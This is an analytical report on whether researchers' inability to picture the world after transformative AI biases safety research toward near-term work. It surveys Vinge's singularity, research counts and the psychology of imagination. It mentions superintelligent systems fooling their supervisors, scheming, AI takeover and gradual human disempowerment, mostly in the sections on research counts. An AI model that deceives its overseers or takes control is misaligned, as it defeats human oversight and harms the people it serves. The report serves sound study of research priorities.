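# Does failure to imagine the world after transformative AI bias safety research toward near-term scenarios?

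## What does the claim say, and what is the prediction wall?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some harms could come from systems that companies already sell, which might help an amateur build a weapon. Others could arise only in a world that AI has already transformed, where machines do most of the work and most of the thinking. Some people argue that researchers neglect that later world because they cannot imagine it, and study the period before it instead.

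The complaint draws on an older idea that people can no longer usefully predict or picture events past some point close to the arrival of very powerful AI. This report calls that supposed point the "prediction wall", a phrase that appears to have no single established source. The ideas it covers come partly from a science-fiction writer's trouble with a plot.

### Basic terms

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Readers kept underestimating how large a change this meant, so Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* (2019), charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The chart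 shows a much larger change after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about a change of that size.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a very high bar. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Transformative AI is a broader idea and may well come first, because a system could upend the economy without matching people at everything.

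A *threat model* is an account of how a particular harm would come about, step by step. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides it into a development model, which explains how people come to build the powerful system, and a risk model, which explains how that system leads to catastrophe. Some definitions are narrower. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use AI to produce catastrophic outcomes. That wording implies that someone is behind the threat, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that some AI risks have no clear villain. The broad sense is more useful here because nobody intends several of the harms that people fear most from the world after transformative AI.

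Threat models also influence research. *Threat Model Literature Review* judged published threat models by how well they helped its writers think of and choose projects in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people want. If researchers pick projects this way, a danger with no written threat model will tend to attract little work.

The *early period* is the time up to and shortly after the arrival of transformative AI, while humans still do most strategic thinking. The *later period* is the time after that, when AI does most research, work and strategic thinking. No fixed date divides them. *Which questions can't we punt?*, a memo on priorities in AI strategy, suggests that the early period ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches a hundred times its present level. The memo's guess is that this will happen about five years after it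 was written, with a range of roughly one and a half to fifteen years. The boundary may be blurred in any case, since Genewein and colleagues think a series of transformative changes is a better picture than a single large step.

AI help for would-be makers of biological weapons is a typical early-period threat. A model gives someone with bad intentions and little training guidance that once required an expert, and that person gets further than they could have alone. According to the announcement of the 2026 International AI Safety Report carried by the Australian news agency AAP, several AI companies released new models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Apart from the model, everything in this scenario is familiar, including the laboratories, the police and the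 criminal.

One example from the later period is *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans lose influence without a sudden takeover as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a mild form of it. Wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy, but people live well on dividends, state transfers or a basic income. Growth figures are strong, while AI systems make more of the economic decisions and control more of the resources. Eventually nearly all economic activity serves AI operations, and humanity can no longer direct resources to ends it chooses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that, since people delegate all the time, handing decisions to machines is a disaster only if humanity permanently loses every realistic means of taking them back.

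### Where the wall comes from

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, never wrote the story he considered the important one, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, but the editor John Campbell rejected it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the rejection letter from one of Vinge's books: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to think that Campbell had identified a general problem, which is that writers can extrapolate future gadgets but not what a character smarter than themselves would do.

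He turned this into a thesis about history in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The essay draws on I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would bring about a future as different from the human past as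 humans are from the lower animals, and Vinge called this event the Singularity.

The wall appears in a passage about his fellow novelists. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead. Now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable in the near future, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond the wall. This is testimony about what novelists found they could convincingly write, and further argument is needed before it supports a claim about what anyone could know.

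Vinge himself also speculated about what lay beyond the wall. He admitted to having "only analogies" for what would come a month or two after the event, but he used them at some length. He considered human extinction, a world in which superhuman minds treat people as people treat animals, and one in which minds of roughly human ability serve as components inside larger ones. He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind. He suggested that a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never add up to a human insight. He thought much speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak sort, although the strong sort was the better guide to the world that would follow.

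Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on a mailing list from 6 to 20 September 1998. Vinge was surprised that the commenters objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, because earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level thought can understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was ready to defend a milder version, that progress driven by superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

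In the same exchange, Hanson made an early form of the complaint about imagination. He wrote that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" that kept many capable people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point, and that some of Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge, the person most responsible for the image of the wall, replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans and that, if the transition turned out to be gradual, doing so was "a matter of life and death". He also recommended thinking in scenarios, which could help people identify symptoms to watch for and the safest strategies.

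### Testing the argument with chess

The *event horizon thesis* is a more formal defence of the wall, named after the boundary beyond which light cannot escape a black hole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), distinguished two versions. The core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction, and different in kind from a world with better gadgets. The strong claim is that the future after such minds appear is "absolutely unpredictable".

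According to LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis*, humans cannot always predict what a superintelligence would do, because anyone who could would be a superintelligence, and no human is one.

Chess illustrates the reasoning. Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If a novice could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, she could play those moves and be as strong as Deep Blue. She is not that strong, so there must be some positions where she cannot predict its move. This shows only that she cannot foresee every move, whereas the strong claim requires that she can foresee nothing important.

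She can foresee who will win, which is very important. Yudkowsky makes this point in *Belief in Intelligence* with a game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". An onlooker too weak at chess to tell the two apart by their moves would guess the same next move for either of them. He can still predict that Kasparov will win, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is confident enough of the destination to have booked a flight.

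Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to explain where this knowledge comes from. In each position, the novice writes down how likely she thinks each of Deep Blue's possible moves is. If there are twenty legal moves and she has no idea which it will play, she can give each of them 5 per cent. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using her percentages. She now has the same expectations about the next move for both opponents, but different expectations about the game. If Deep Blue plays a move she thought unlikely, she should conclude that the move is good for reasons she missed and that her prospects are worse than she believed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Her expectations about the game differ because she knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, and no list of probabilities for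 single moves includes that knowledge.

So we can predict past the wall under certain conditions. The airport passenger must know what his friend wants, and must have reason to think that the friend plans well and knows the city. In chess, we know what the player wants because the rules define winning. No rules define the goals at work in the world after transformative AI, which may contain many powerful systems with different goals, along with companies and states. Even if we correctly forecast that some system will get what it wants, we still won't know what daily life is like for everyone else. The chess reply therefore shows that we can know something about that world, but only in coarse terms.

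Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more pessimistic. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argue that intelligence may be precisely the property that makes a system hard to predict, and that the problem of predicting smarter systems may have no solution. If so, they write, nobody could foresee the results of advanced AI, and AI safety would need a radical rethink. Their intuition fits Deep Blue's moves much better than the result of the game, which was easier to predict. It is strongest when a system's goals are unknown, but even then there are two other sources of knowledge. One is that different goals often require similar means. Arbital gives the example of an engineer who finds a well-made alien machine and can recognise pipes and power cables without knowing its ultimate purpose, because many purposes require moving energy efficiently. The other is that superintelligence would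 have limits. Genewein and colleagues call it "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation constrain any mind. They suggest studying it both from above, through those limits, and from below, by extrapolating from present systems.

### Predicting, picturing and acting

People who invoke the prediction wall often conflate three claims: that nobody can predict the period after transformative AI, that nobody can picture it, and that nobody can act on what they foresee of it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

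Someone watching Kasparov play chess can be sure that he will win without being able to picture the final position. Similarly, someone might be confident that AI systems will one day make most economic decisions but be unable to describe an ordinary day in that world. Novelists picture futures without predicting them. For a science-fiction convention in 1996, Vinge described billions of linked minds that merge, split and trade knowledge much as bacteria trade genes, so that the losers of a contest live on inside the winners. He offered this as one example of what an unknowable future might be like, not as a forecast.

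Knowing enough about a future to act on it is different from being able to describe it. The airport passenger knows almost nothing about the route, but enough to decide when to pack. People can also describe a future at length without learning what to do about it this year. *Which questions can't we punt?* takes roughly this view of the most distant stages, which lie past what it calls a "foresight horizon". It suggests that reasoning backwards from those stages to present choices, across several eras of upheaval, is unlikely to give trustworthy conclusions.

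The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An exercise that makes the later period vivid might help researchers who cannot picture it. It would not make their predictions more accurate, and could make them less accurate if they mistook a vivid story for a likely one. More imagination would not help people who see the problem clearly but cannot do anything useful about it.

### A tilt need not be a bias

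If safety researchers spend more effort on the early period than on the later one, their work has a *tilt*. The tilt is a *bias* only if they would not endorse that division of effort on reflection. A woman of twenty-five who puts nothing into a pension because she is paying off an expensive loan has a tilt towards the present and can defend it. Her friend who saves nothing because old age never seems quite real to him may well regret it once someone shows him the sums. Neither contributes to a pension, so their contributions alone don't show which of them is biased.

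*Which questions can't we punt?* openly recommends that AI strategy research focus on the decisions that cannot wait, because there are more open questions than people to work on them, and future researchers with AI assistance should be able to handle many of the later ones better. Whether or not that reasoning is right, a researcher who focuses on near-term questions because of it has not failed to imagine the later ones.

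Researchers can also favour near-term scenarios because of a mistaken argument rather than a failure of imagination. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* criticises the "all or nothing" view that everything depends on alignment: either people fail to align AI and lose control permanently, or they succeed and then use it to solve all their other problems. Anyone who believes this has a clear reason to leave the later problems alone. The paper argues that the belief is mistaken, and that challenges such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space need advance preparation. Being better able to imagine the later world might or might not lead someone to give up this belief.

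### The four parts of the claim

The charge that a failure of imagination distorts AI safety research therefore contains four separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **The tilt exists.** Researchers devote more work to the early period than to the later one. This is a matter of counting, though the count depends on where one files work such as the alignment of superintelligence, which people would have to do early to prevent harm later.
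2. **Lack of imagination causes it.** Researchers neglect the later period because they cannot picture it. Showing this means ruling out other explanations, including a deliberate choice to postpone.
3. **The tilt is a mistake.** Some later problems would go better if more people worked on them now. That depends on what present work can achieve and on what it would displace.
4. **Structured methods would correct it.** The usual candidates are scenario planning, which tests decisions against several different futures, and wargames, in which the players' choices change what happens next. These methods would have to shift what researchers work on, and shift it for the better.

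Some parts of the claim can be true while others are false. If the tilt is a mistake but comes from a bad argument or from how funders allocate money, the field has a real problem, but exercises in imagination are the wrong way to fix it. If researchers cannot picture the later period but most work on it should wait anyway, their near-term focus is right only by luck. And a wargame could considerably widen its players' imagination without changing which projects they work on.

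## How much AI safety research deals with the period after transformative AI?

Nobody appears to have counted AI safety research by the period it deals with. People have counted it by method, topic, employer and year, and each of these counts gives some evidence about the tilt toward near-term scenarios. To estimate how much research deals with the period after transformative AI, one has to re-sort the research in one of these counts.

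### What people have counted

The widest counts cover whole conferences. *Brainrot* (2026) found more than 2,000 papers on AI safety at leading AI venues in 2025, about 12 per cent of everything those venues published, up from roughly 600, or 9 per cent, in 2022. The most common topics by a wide margin were "information hazards", where a model reveals private or dangerous information, and discrimination and hate speech. Malicious users and harmful content came next.

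Present models can already cause all of these harms, so this count shows an enormous tilt toward near-term work, mostly because of what it includes under "safety". Someone who studies why a chatbot leaks personal data is probably interested in privacy and never weighed that topic against what happens to humanity after superintelligence. The complaint about imagination concerns researchers who worry about transformative AI, and conference-wide totals mix them with a much larger group of other researchers.

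*Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on an even larger collection, 69,344 papers that ten venues accepted between 2020 and 2025. It measures how much of this research concerns safety, ethics or race, and compares the methods and kinds of evidence that safety and ethics papers use. It doesn't sort the papers by the period they study. Adding that category would take fairly little work because the abstracts are already collected, and it would test for a bias toward near-term scenarios much better than anything now available. The count would need to give shares as well as totals, because the field is growing fast. NeurIPS, one of the ten venues, accepted 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025.

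Other counts cover only the companies that build the most advanced models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on technical research into developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. It counts each paper once, in the category that fits best. Thirty-one papers (39 per cent) dealt with improving the human feedback that developers use to train models, and nineteen (24 per cent) with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing internally. Ten dealt with robustness and nine with safety evaluations.

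Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from AI systems interacting with each other. A world where AI does most of the work would be full of such interactions, so of all the results in their count, this one bears most directly on the later period. It is weak evidence, because companies don't publish everything and the count excluded governance and research on the wider settings in which AI operates, where one might expect to find work on the later period. The large human-feedback category also includes some research aimed at the more distant future. In one experiment, a weak model evaluated a much more capable one, as a stand-in for people judging the work of future superhuman systems.

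*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and divides the credit for each among its authors' institutions. Companies produced the equivalent of 255 papers on safety and reliability out of 1,272 on generative AI, or one in five. Universities produced 438 out of 3,140, about one in seven. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and consistently gave low priority to governance and to risks that appear after deployment. Deployment risks arise once customers are using a model, which is still well inside the early period, so the companies have published relatively little even about the near-term effects of their products.

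### Sorting one field by period

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series, is the most detailed survey of the narrower field. It covers technical work from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025 that was meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects. The reviewers gathered more than 3,000 links from preprints, forums, blogs and conferences, filtered them with the help of a language model, and sorted the remaining ones by hand into research agendas. They spent about two hours on each agenda and call the result shallow, though they also asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

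*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists "some outputs", mainly papers and blog posts, for most agendas. These lists have 772 entries in total, excluding the separate lists for each company. The table groups the entries into eight areas and assigns each to the early period, the later period or both. "Both" covers current research on problems that would matter most once AI is far more capable.

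| Research area | Listed outputs | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, steering and monitoring current models | 222 | 29% | Early |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% | Both |
| Evaluations and deliberate attacks on models | 183 | 24% | Early |
| Theory of agents, goals and concepts | 65 | 8% | Both |
| Multi-agent work, except the last row | 49 | 6% | Both |
| Using AI to supervise or explain other AI | 25 | 3% | Both |
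| Safety by construction, such as formal guarantees | 13 | 2% | Both |
| "Aligning what?", on AI-assisted institutions, economies and cultures | 13 | 2% | Later |

On the strictest definition, only the last row counts as research on the later period, and its share is under 2 per cent. Including the rest of the multi-agent work, on topics such as how AI agents bargain, collude or obey the law, raises the share to 8 per cent. That figure is too high in one respect, because some of the added work deals with agents that companies already sell.

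The share changes most when one includes work on aligning superintelligence, the aim of much of the theoretical research. "Tiling agents" research, for instance, is about how a system could rewrite itself repeatedly without losing its original goals. Research on AI supervision covers how weaker overseers could keep stronger systems in check, and work on safety by construction aims for guarantees that would hold even if nobody trusted the system. Counting these three areas as work on the later period brings the share to 21 per cent.

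Interpretability is the hardest area to classify, because researchers test its methods on present models but many of them hope eventually to catch a much more capable system deceiving its overseers. If all interpretability work counts as later-period work, the later period's share rises to 48 per cent. Arb Research also labels many agendas with the deep problems they might help to solve. It applies the label "superintelligence can fool human supervisors" to tests for scheming and to the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Classifying agendas by those labels could eliminate the early-period majority.

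However, a researcher who works on keeping a superintelligent system honest need not think about the world around it, such as who owns things, how people earn a living, and what elections decide. The complaint about imagination is mainly about that world, so the stricter figures, between 2 and 8 per cent, are more relevant. The higher figures are a good reply to the cruder charge that safety researchers think only about today's chatbots.

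These percentages are rough because the same work can appear under several agendas (Petri, a tool for auditing models, is listed three times) and a short blog post counts as much as a long paper. A reader from AE Studio, a company in the review, found that the three papers credited to the company had invented titles, although the links led to real work. The list now has the right titles, and the error would not have changed the totals.

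Classifying papers by agenda can also hide work on the later period. The list for "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple tools to immediate safety problems, includes *Agentic Interpretability: A Strategy Against Gradual Disempowerment*. The original *Gradual Disempowerment* paper is under "Aligned to who?", a heading about whose values AI should follow. A paper-by-paper count would move both into the later period and presumably move some multi-agent papers out of it.

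More seriously, the review leaves out policy, strategy, AI rights and indirect risks, which are often the subjects that people studying the world after transformative AI work on. The 2 to 8 per cent therefore covers only technical research, and no comparable figure exists for the rest of the field.

### Staff and money

Staff numbers suggest a stronger tilt towards near-term work than publications do. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment" (nudging models towards better behaviour by adjusting their outputs), more than 100 on capability evaluations, and 100 to 200 on reverse-engineering models. It estimates that five to ten work on the agenda called "Aligning what?". The estimates for all six multi-agent agendas total 40 to 65, which may count some people twice.

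Arb Research's figure of more than 500 people on one technical agenda includes the teams at most large AI companies that turn a raw model into a usable product. A narrower count leaves out most of these teams. It found that organisations devoted to AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, some 600 of them on technical work, so the 500 are not a subset of those 600. Whether the product teams do safety research is debatable, since customers also want models that follow instructions. Without them, the gap between early and later work is much smaller but still wide, with at least ten times as many people working on reverse-engineering alone as on "Aligning what?".

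Arb Research estimates that safety staff of any kind make up under 5 per cent of employees at each of the five large Western AI developers it compares, and under 1 per cent at one of them.

There is no good breakdown of funding by period. The shallow review names funders but does not add up their grants. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large funder in the field that is now called Coefficient Giving, listed 21 technical research areas when it invited applications for about $40 million. It starred the areas it most wanted to fund, which included "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment", meaning ways of getting round a model's safeguards and cases where a model misbehaves without anyone intending it. The list doesn't show how much each area received, and it covers only technical work, so the same funder may have supported later-period research through other programmes.

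Official priorities follow a similar pattern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) opens with chapters on assessing risk and on developing trustworthy systems. The risk chapter includes "loss-of-control risk assessment" and a section on predicting the wider effects of AI, both of which could extend to the period after transformative AI. However, loss of control gets about one page, while system evaluations get about three.

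### How companies score on existential risk

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year on their practices and plans as well as their research. The grades therefore show whether companies are preparing for the worst outcomes. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators. Four of these concern existential safety, which is roughly whether a company has a credible way to prevent its most advanced systems from causing a permanent catastrophe.

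Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+ for existential safety, and Google DeepMind got a D. Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F. Existential safety was the industry's weakest of the six domains. (The accompanying text gives the highest grade as C-, but the highest in the table is D+.) The Independent reported that in the previous edition, from December 2025, none of the eight companies scored above a D and five got an F. The best grade has since risen slightly, and the addition of Mistral to the index has brought the number of Fs to six.

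Seven of the nine companies got better grades for "current harms" than for existential safety, and the other two, xAI and Mistral, failed both. On current harms, Anthropic got a B-, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

This is consistent with a bias toward near-term scenarios, but there are other possible explanations. Good grades may be harder to earn in existential safety because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, whereas methods for filtering abusive text are widely known. The panel grades against absolute standards and averages the experts' grades without publishing them individually. It also had more evidence on some companies than on others. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), only five companies answered the institute's survey, and the four that did not (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) all received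 failing grades in existential safety.

Existential safety also differs from planning for the later period. The Future of Life Institute singled out four kinds of effort as constructive: filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring commitments, provisions against loss of control, and OpenAI's call for new governance institutions. Only the last has much to do with how a transformed world would run. The panel still judged the efforts "entirely inadequate", and questioned the field's reliance on interpretability and on reading models' reasoning because "detection is not prevention". A company could fix all these problems and get an A without having a view on how people will support themselves when AI does their jobs.

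### What researchers say matters

If researchers thought most of the danger lay in the period after transformative AI but worked mainly on the earlier one, that mismatch would be some evidence of a bias. Surveys come close to testing for it. In 2021 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked the relevant group, researchers in AI safety and governance, to weigh several routes to existential catastrophe, including takeover by a superintelligent system, a more gradual loss of control, war and deliberate misuse. But the scenarios differ in how the catastrophe happens, not when, and a war over AI could break out before or after the economy has been transformed.

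*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is a more recent survey of AI experts in general ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster). It asked them how convincing they found various threat models. Many were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, and those who knew least about these ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. A low rating is therefore hard to interpret, because the expert may have examined the threat model and rejected it, or may never have encountered it before the survey.

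Neither survey included a question about how researchers would divide effort between the two periods. A survey of which scenarios researchers consider likely couldn't settle this, because the most likely danger isn't always the best one to work on. It would be more useful to ask safety researchers what share of the field's work should deal with the later period and compare their answers with the work they do, but nobody seems to have done this.

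### A growing later-period literature

Little work deals with the later period, but the amount is growing. "Multi-agent first", the part of the shallow review that contains "Aligning what?", was a new section in 2025, though that may partly be because the reviewers reorganised their categories that year. They also warn that their list grew from about 300 links the year before to about 800 partly because they searched harder. They estimate that technical safety as a whole is growing by around 20 per cent a year, but there is no separate estimate for later-period work.

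The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest in machine learning, had a 2026 workshop on science and society after AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people). Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, so this is better evidence of interest in the subject than of settled results. One workshop paper, *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), argues that institutions that focus on visible crises will gradually push humans out of decisions. It is set "circa 2049", is a few pages long, and was written by one author on a research fellowship. Such papers take little work to produce, so a few enthusiasts could quickly multiply their number without much change in what the field as a whole does.

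Forethought, the research group behind *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, represents a more lasting commitment to this research. It studies the transition to a world with highly advanced AI and what comes after, including the issues that paper said need advance preparation. It had about eight people in 2025, about as many as in all of "Aligning what?".

The companies have begun to do some of this work too. Anthropic has a team on model welfare, which considers whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and another on AI's effects on society. Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI*, the report on superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues, and helps fund outside research on how multiple AI systems interact. OpenAI, by contrast, no longer has its Superalignment team, which it set up to work out how to align superintelligence. Arb Research could identify no named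 successor, although OpenAI still has several other safety teams.

Company priorities can also change quickly. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the three leading companies on controlling AI systems that their developers do not trust. The shallow review, which covers a period starting four months after theirs ended, lists 22 outputs on that problem and names all three companies among those working on it. If interest in multi-agent or later-period research grew as quickly, the figures here could be out of date within a year or two.

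Dozens of people, rather than hundreds, probably work mainly on the world after transformative AI. This is a guess based on incomplete lists of known groups. It leaves out most of the economists, lawyers and philosophers who study automation, machine rights or the concentration of power without calling their work AI safety, and nobody has counted them.

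## Is lack of imagination the cause, or are there other reasons?

Technical AI safety researchers publish little about how a world transformed by AI would work, and there are at least four possible reasons. The researchers may be unable to picture such a world, or they may picture it well enough but see no way to test ideas about it. Their employers may need them for other work, or they may have decided the subject can wait. All four could be partly true, but each leads to different predictions.

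| Explanation | What researchers would neglect | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of imagination | Problems that are hard to picture | Work increases after someone describes a problem vividly |
| Lack of tractability | Problems that are hard to test | Work increases after someone finds a method, however familiar the problem |
| Employers' needs | Problems that have little to do with products | Researchers change topics when they change jobs |
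| Deliberate choice | Problems that seem able to wait | Researchers give their reasons openly |

Lack of imagination probably plays some part, but there is more direct evidence for lack of tractability and for deliberate choice.

Life after transformative AI is hard to picture, hard to test, of little use to a product team and easy to postpone, so its neglect fits all four explanations. To separate the explanations, we need topics that have only some of these features. Interpretability may be one. Few people can picture what happens among the billions of numbers inside a model, yet about a quarter of the outputs in Arb Research's review are about interpretability, presumably because anyone with access to a model can run experiments. The comparison is imperfect, since picturing a mathematical structure is different from picturing a way of life.

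### How picturing an event affects beliefs

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it or think of examples, a shortcut psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. If AI safety researchers do the same, they will tend to underrate dangers they have never pictured, and may then do too little work on them.

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but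 their predictions of the team's win-loss record were no different. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the result they had imagined, which made no further difference, so imagining the event seems to have been enough to change their expectations.

Imagining can also affect what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments that Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published in 1982. People asked to imagine winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when offered it.

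The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different mechanism. To imagine a possibility, people temporarily assume that it is true and check how well it fits what they know. This changes what information they look for and how they weigh it, and they become more confident in that possibility and less confident in reasonable alternatives. If Koehler is right, a vivid account of one future after transformative AI could make readers take that future more seriously and other futures less seriously.

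These experiments show that picturing an event makes it seem more likely, but the complaint about AI safety depends on the reverse, that people underestimate the likelihood of what they can't picture. Sherman and colleagues came closest to testing this. They found that imagining a disease raised people's estimates of their chance of catching it when the disease was easy to imagine, and lowered them when it was hard. By analogy, a researcher who tries and fails to picture an economy without human workers may conclude that such an economy is unlikely. The result is less informative about a researcher who has never tried.

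*Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports a similar pattern in two experiments with mock jurors who read about murder cases. The jurors gave more weight to the defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

Some of the research behind the availability heuristic is in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) re-examined 200 significant results on "ease of retrieval", the idea that how easily people recall examples affects their judgements. It concluded that publication bias, journals' tendency to print only positive findings, could explain all 200 results. This criticism concerns remembering, so it doesn't refute the experiments on imagining, but it weakens the theory Carroll used to explain the election result.

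More recent experiments suggest that imagining an event strengthens belief that it will happen only when people are unsure about it. In *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events* (2023), Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau had 32 young adults choose ordinary events, such as a bike ride or a museum visit. Five fitted the person's plans for the next month and five did not. Participants imagined each event three times and rated how strongly they believed it would happen. The imagined events became more detailed, but belief in them did not change. In a second experiment, 69 people imagined both events they were certain of and events they were unsure about. Belief rose only for the uncertain events, where the odds of a higher rating were 75 per cent greater by the third time people imagined them.

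If the same is true of large public events, a vivid description will have little effect on someone who has already accepted or dismissed the idea of superintelligence. It could matter more for questions on which researchers have no settled view, which probably include most questions about how people would earn a living or govern themselves after superintelligence.

In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) studied how people judge risks that nobody has experienced. They surveyed 4,525 Americans about Covid in 2020, when the disease was new. On average, respondents thought that it killed 8.6 per cent of the people it infected, while scientific estimates at the time were about 0.68 per cent. People who had recently been in hospital for something else gave an average of 11.8 per cent, against 7.9 per cent for everyone else. Older people were less pessimistic about their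 own chances than younger people were, although older people's real risk was far higher. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that people imagine a new danger by using memories of similar ones, and that less similar memories make this harder. On this account, older respondents had survived many other troubles, and remembering these made death from Covid harder to imagine.

The best psychological support for the imagination explanation is that people draw on memories to imagine the future. An attack with a biological weapon is easy to imagine because it resembles past epidemics and terrorism. Gradual disempowerment has fewer close precedents. A researcher who has spent years watching chatbots misbehave may picture the period after transformative AI as more of the same misbehavior from better chatbots.

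Still, none of these experiments involved researchers choosing what to study, and someone can think an event is likely without wanting to work on it. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) comes closer, since it found that people were more likely to choose an option after imagining it. It left open whether imagining other people's futures has the same effect.

### A danger that people can picture

Neglect of takeover by a superintelligent system would be the hardest to explain by a lack of imagination. Novelists, film-makers and safety researchers have described such a takeover vividly for well over a decade, and Vinge was already writing about human extinction in 1993. If the problem still attracts little work, something else must be keeping researchers away.

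In March 2023, the forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that far fewer people were working on the problem than outsiders assumed. Its writer had also once thought the field was well funded and crowded. More recently, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that parts of alignment were proving easier than researchers had feared, but that the hardest problem remained "untouched". Jan Leike, who used to co-lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the publication that alignment was still "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. That reason has nothing to do with imagination, since researchers knew what they were worried about but had no system to test their methods on.

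The shallow review lists several times as much work on superintelligence as on AI-assisted institutions, economies and cultures. Lack of imagination would explain this difference, since people have described superintelligence most vividly and the other topics least. But research on superintelligence also has a longer history and gives mathematicians and programmers more to do, which would explain the difference too.

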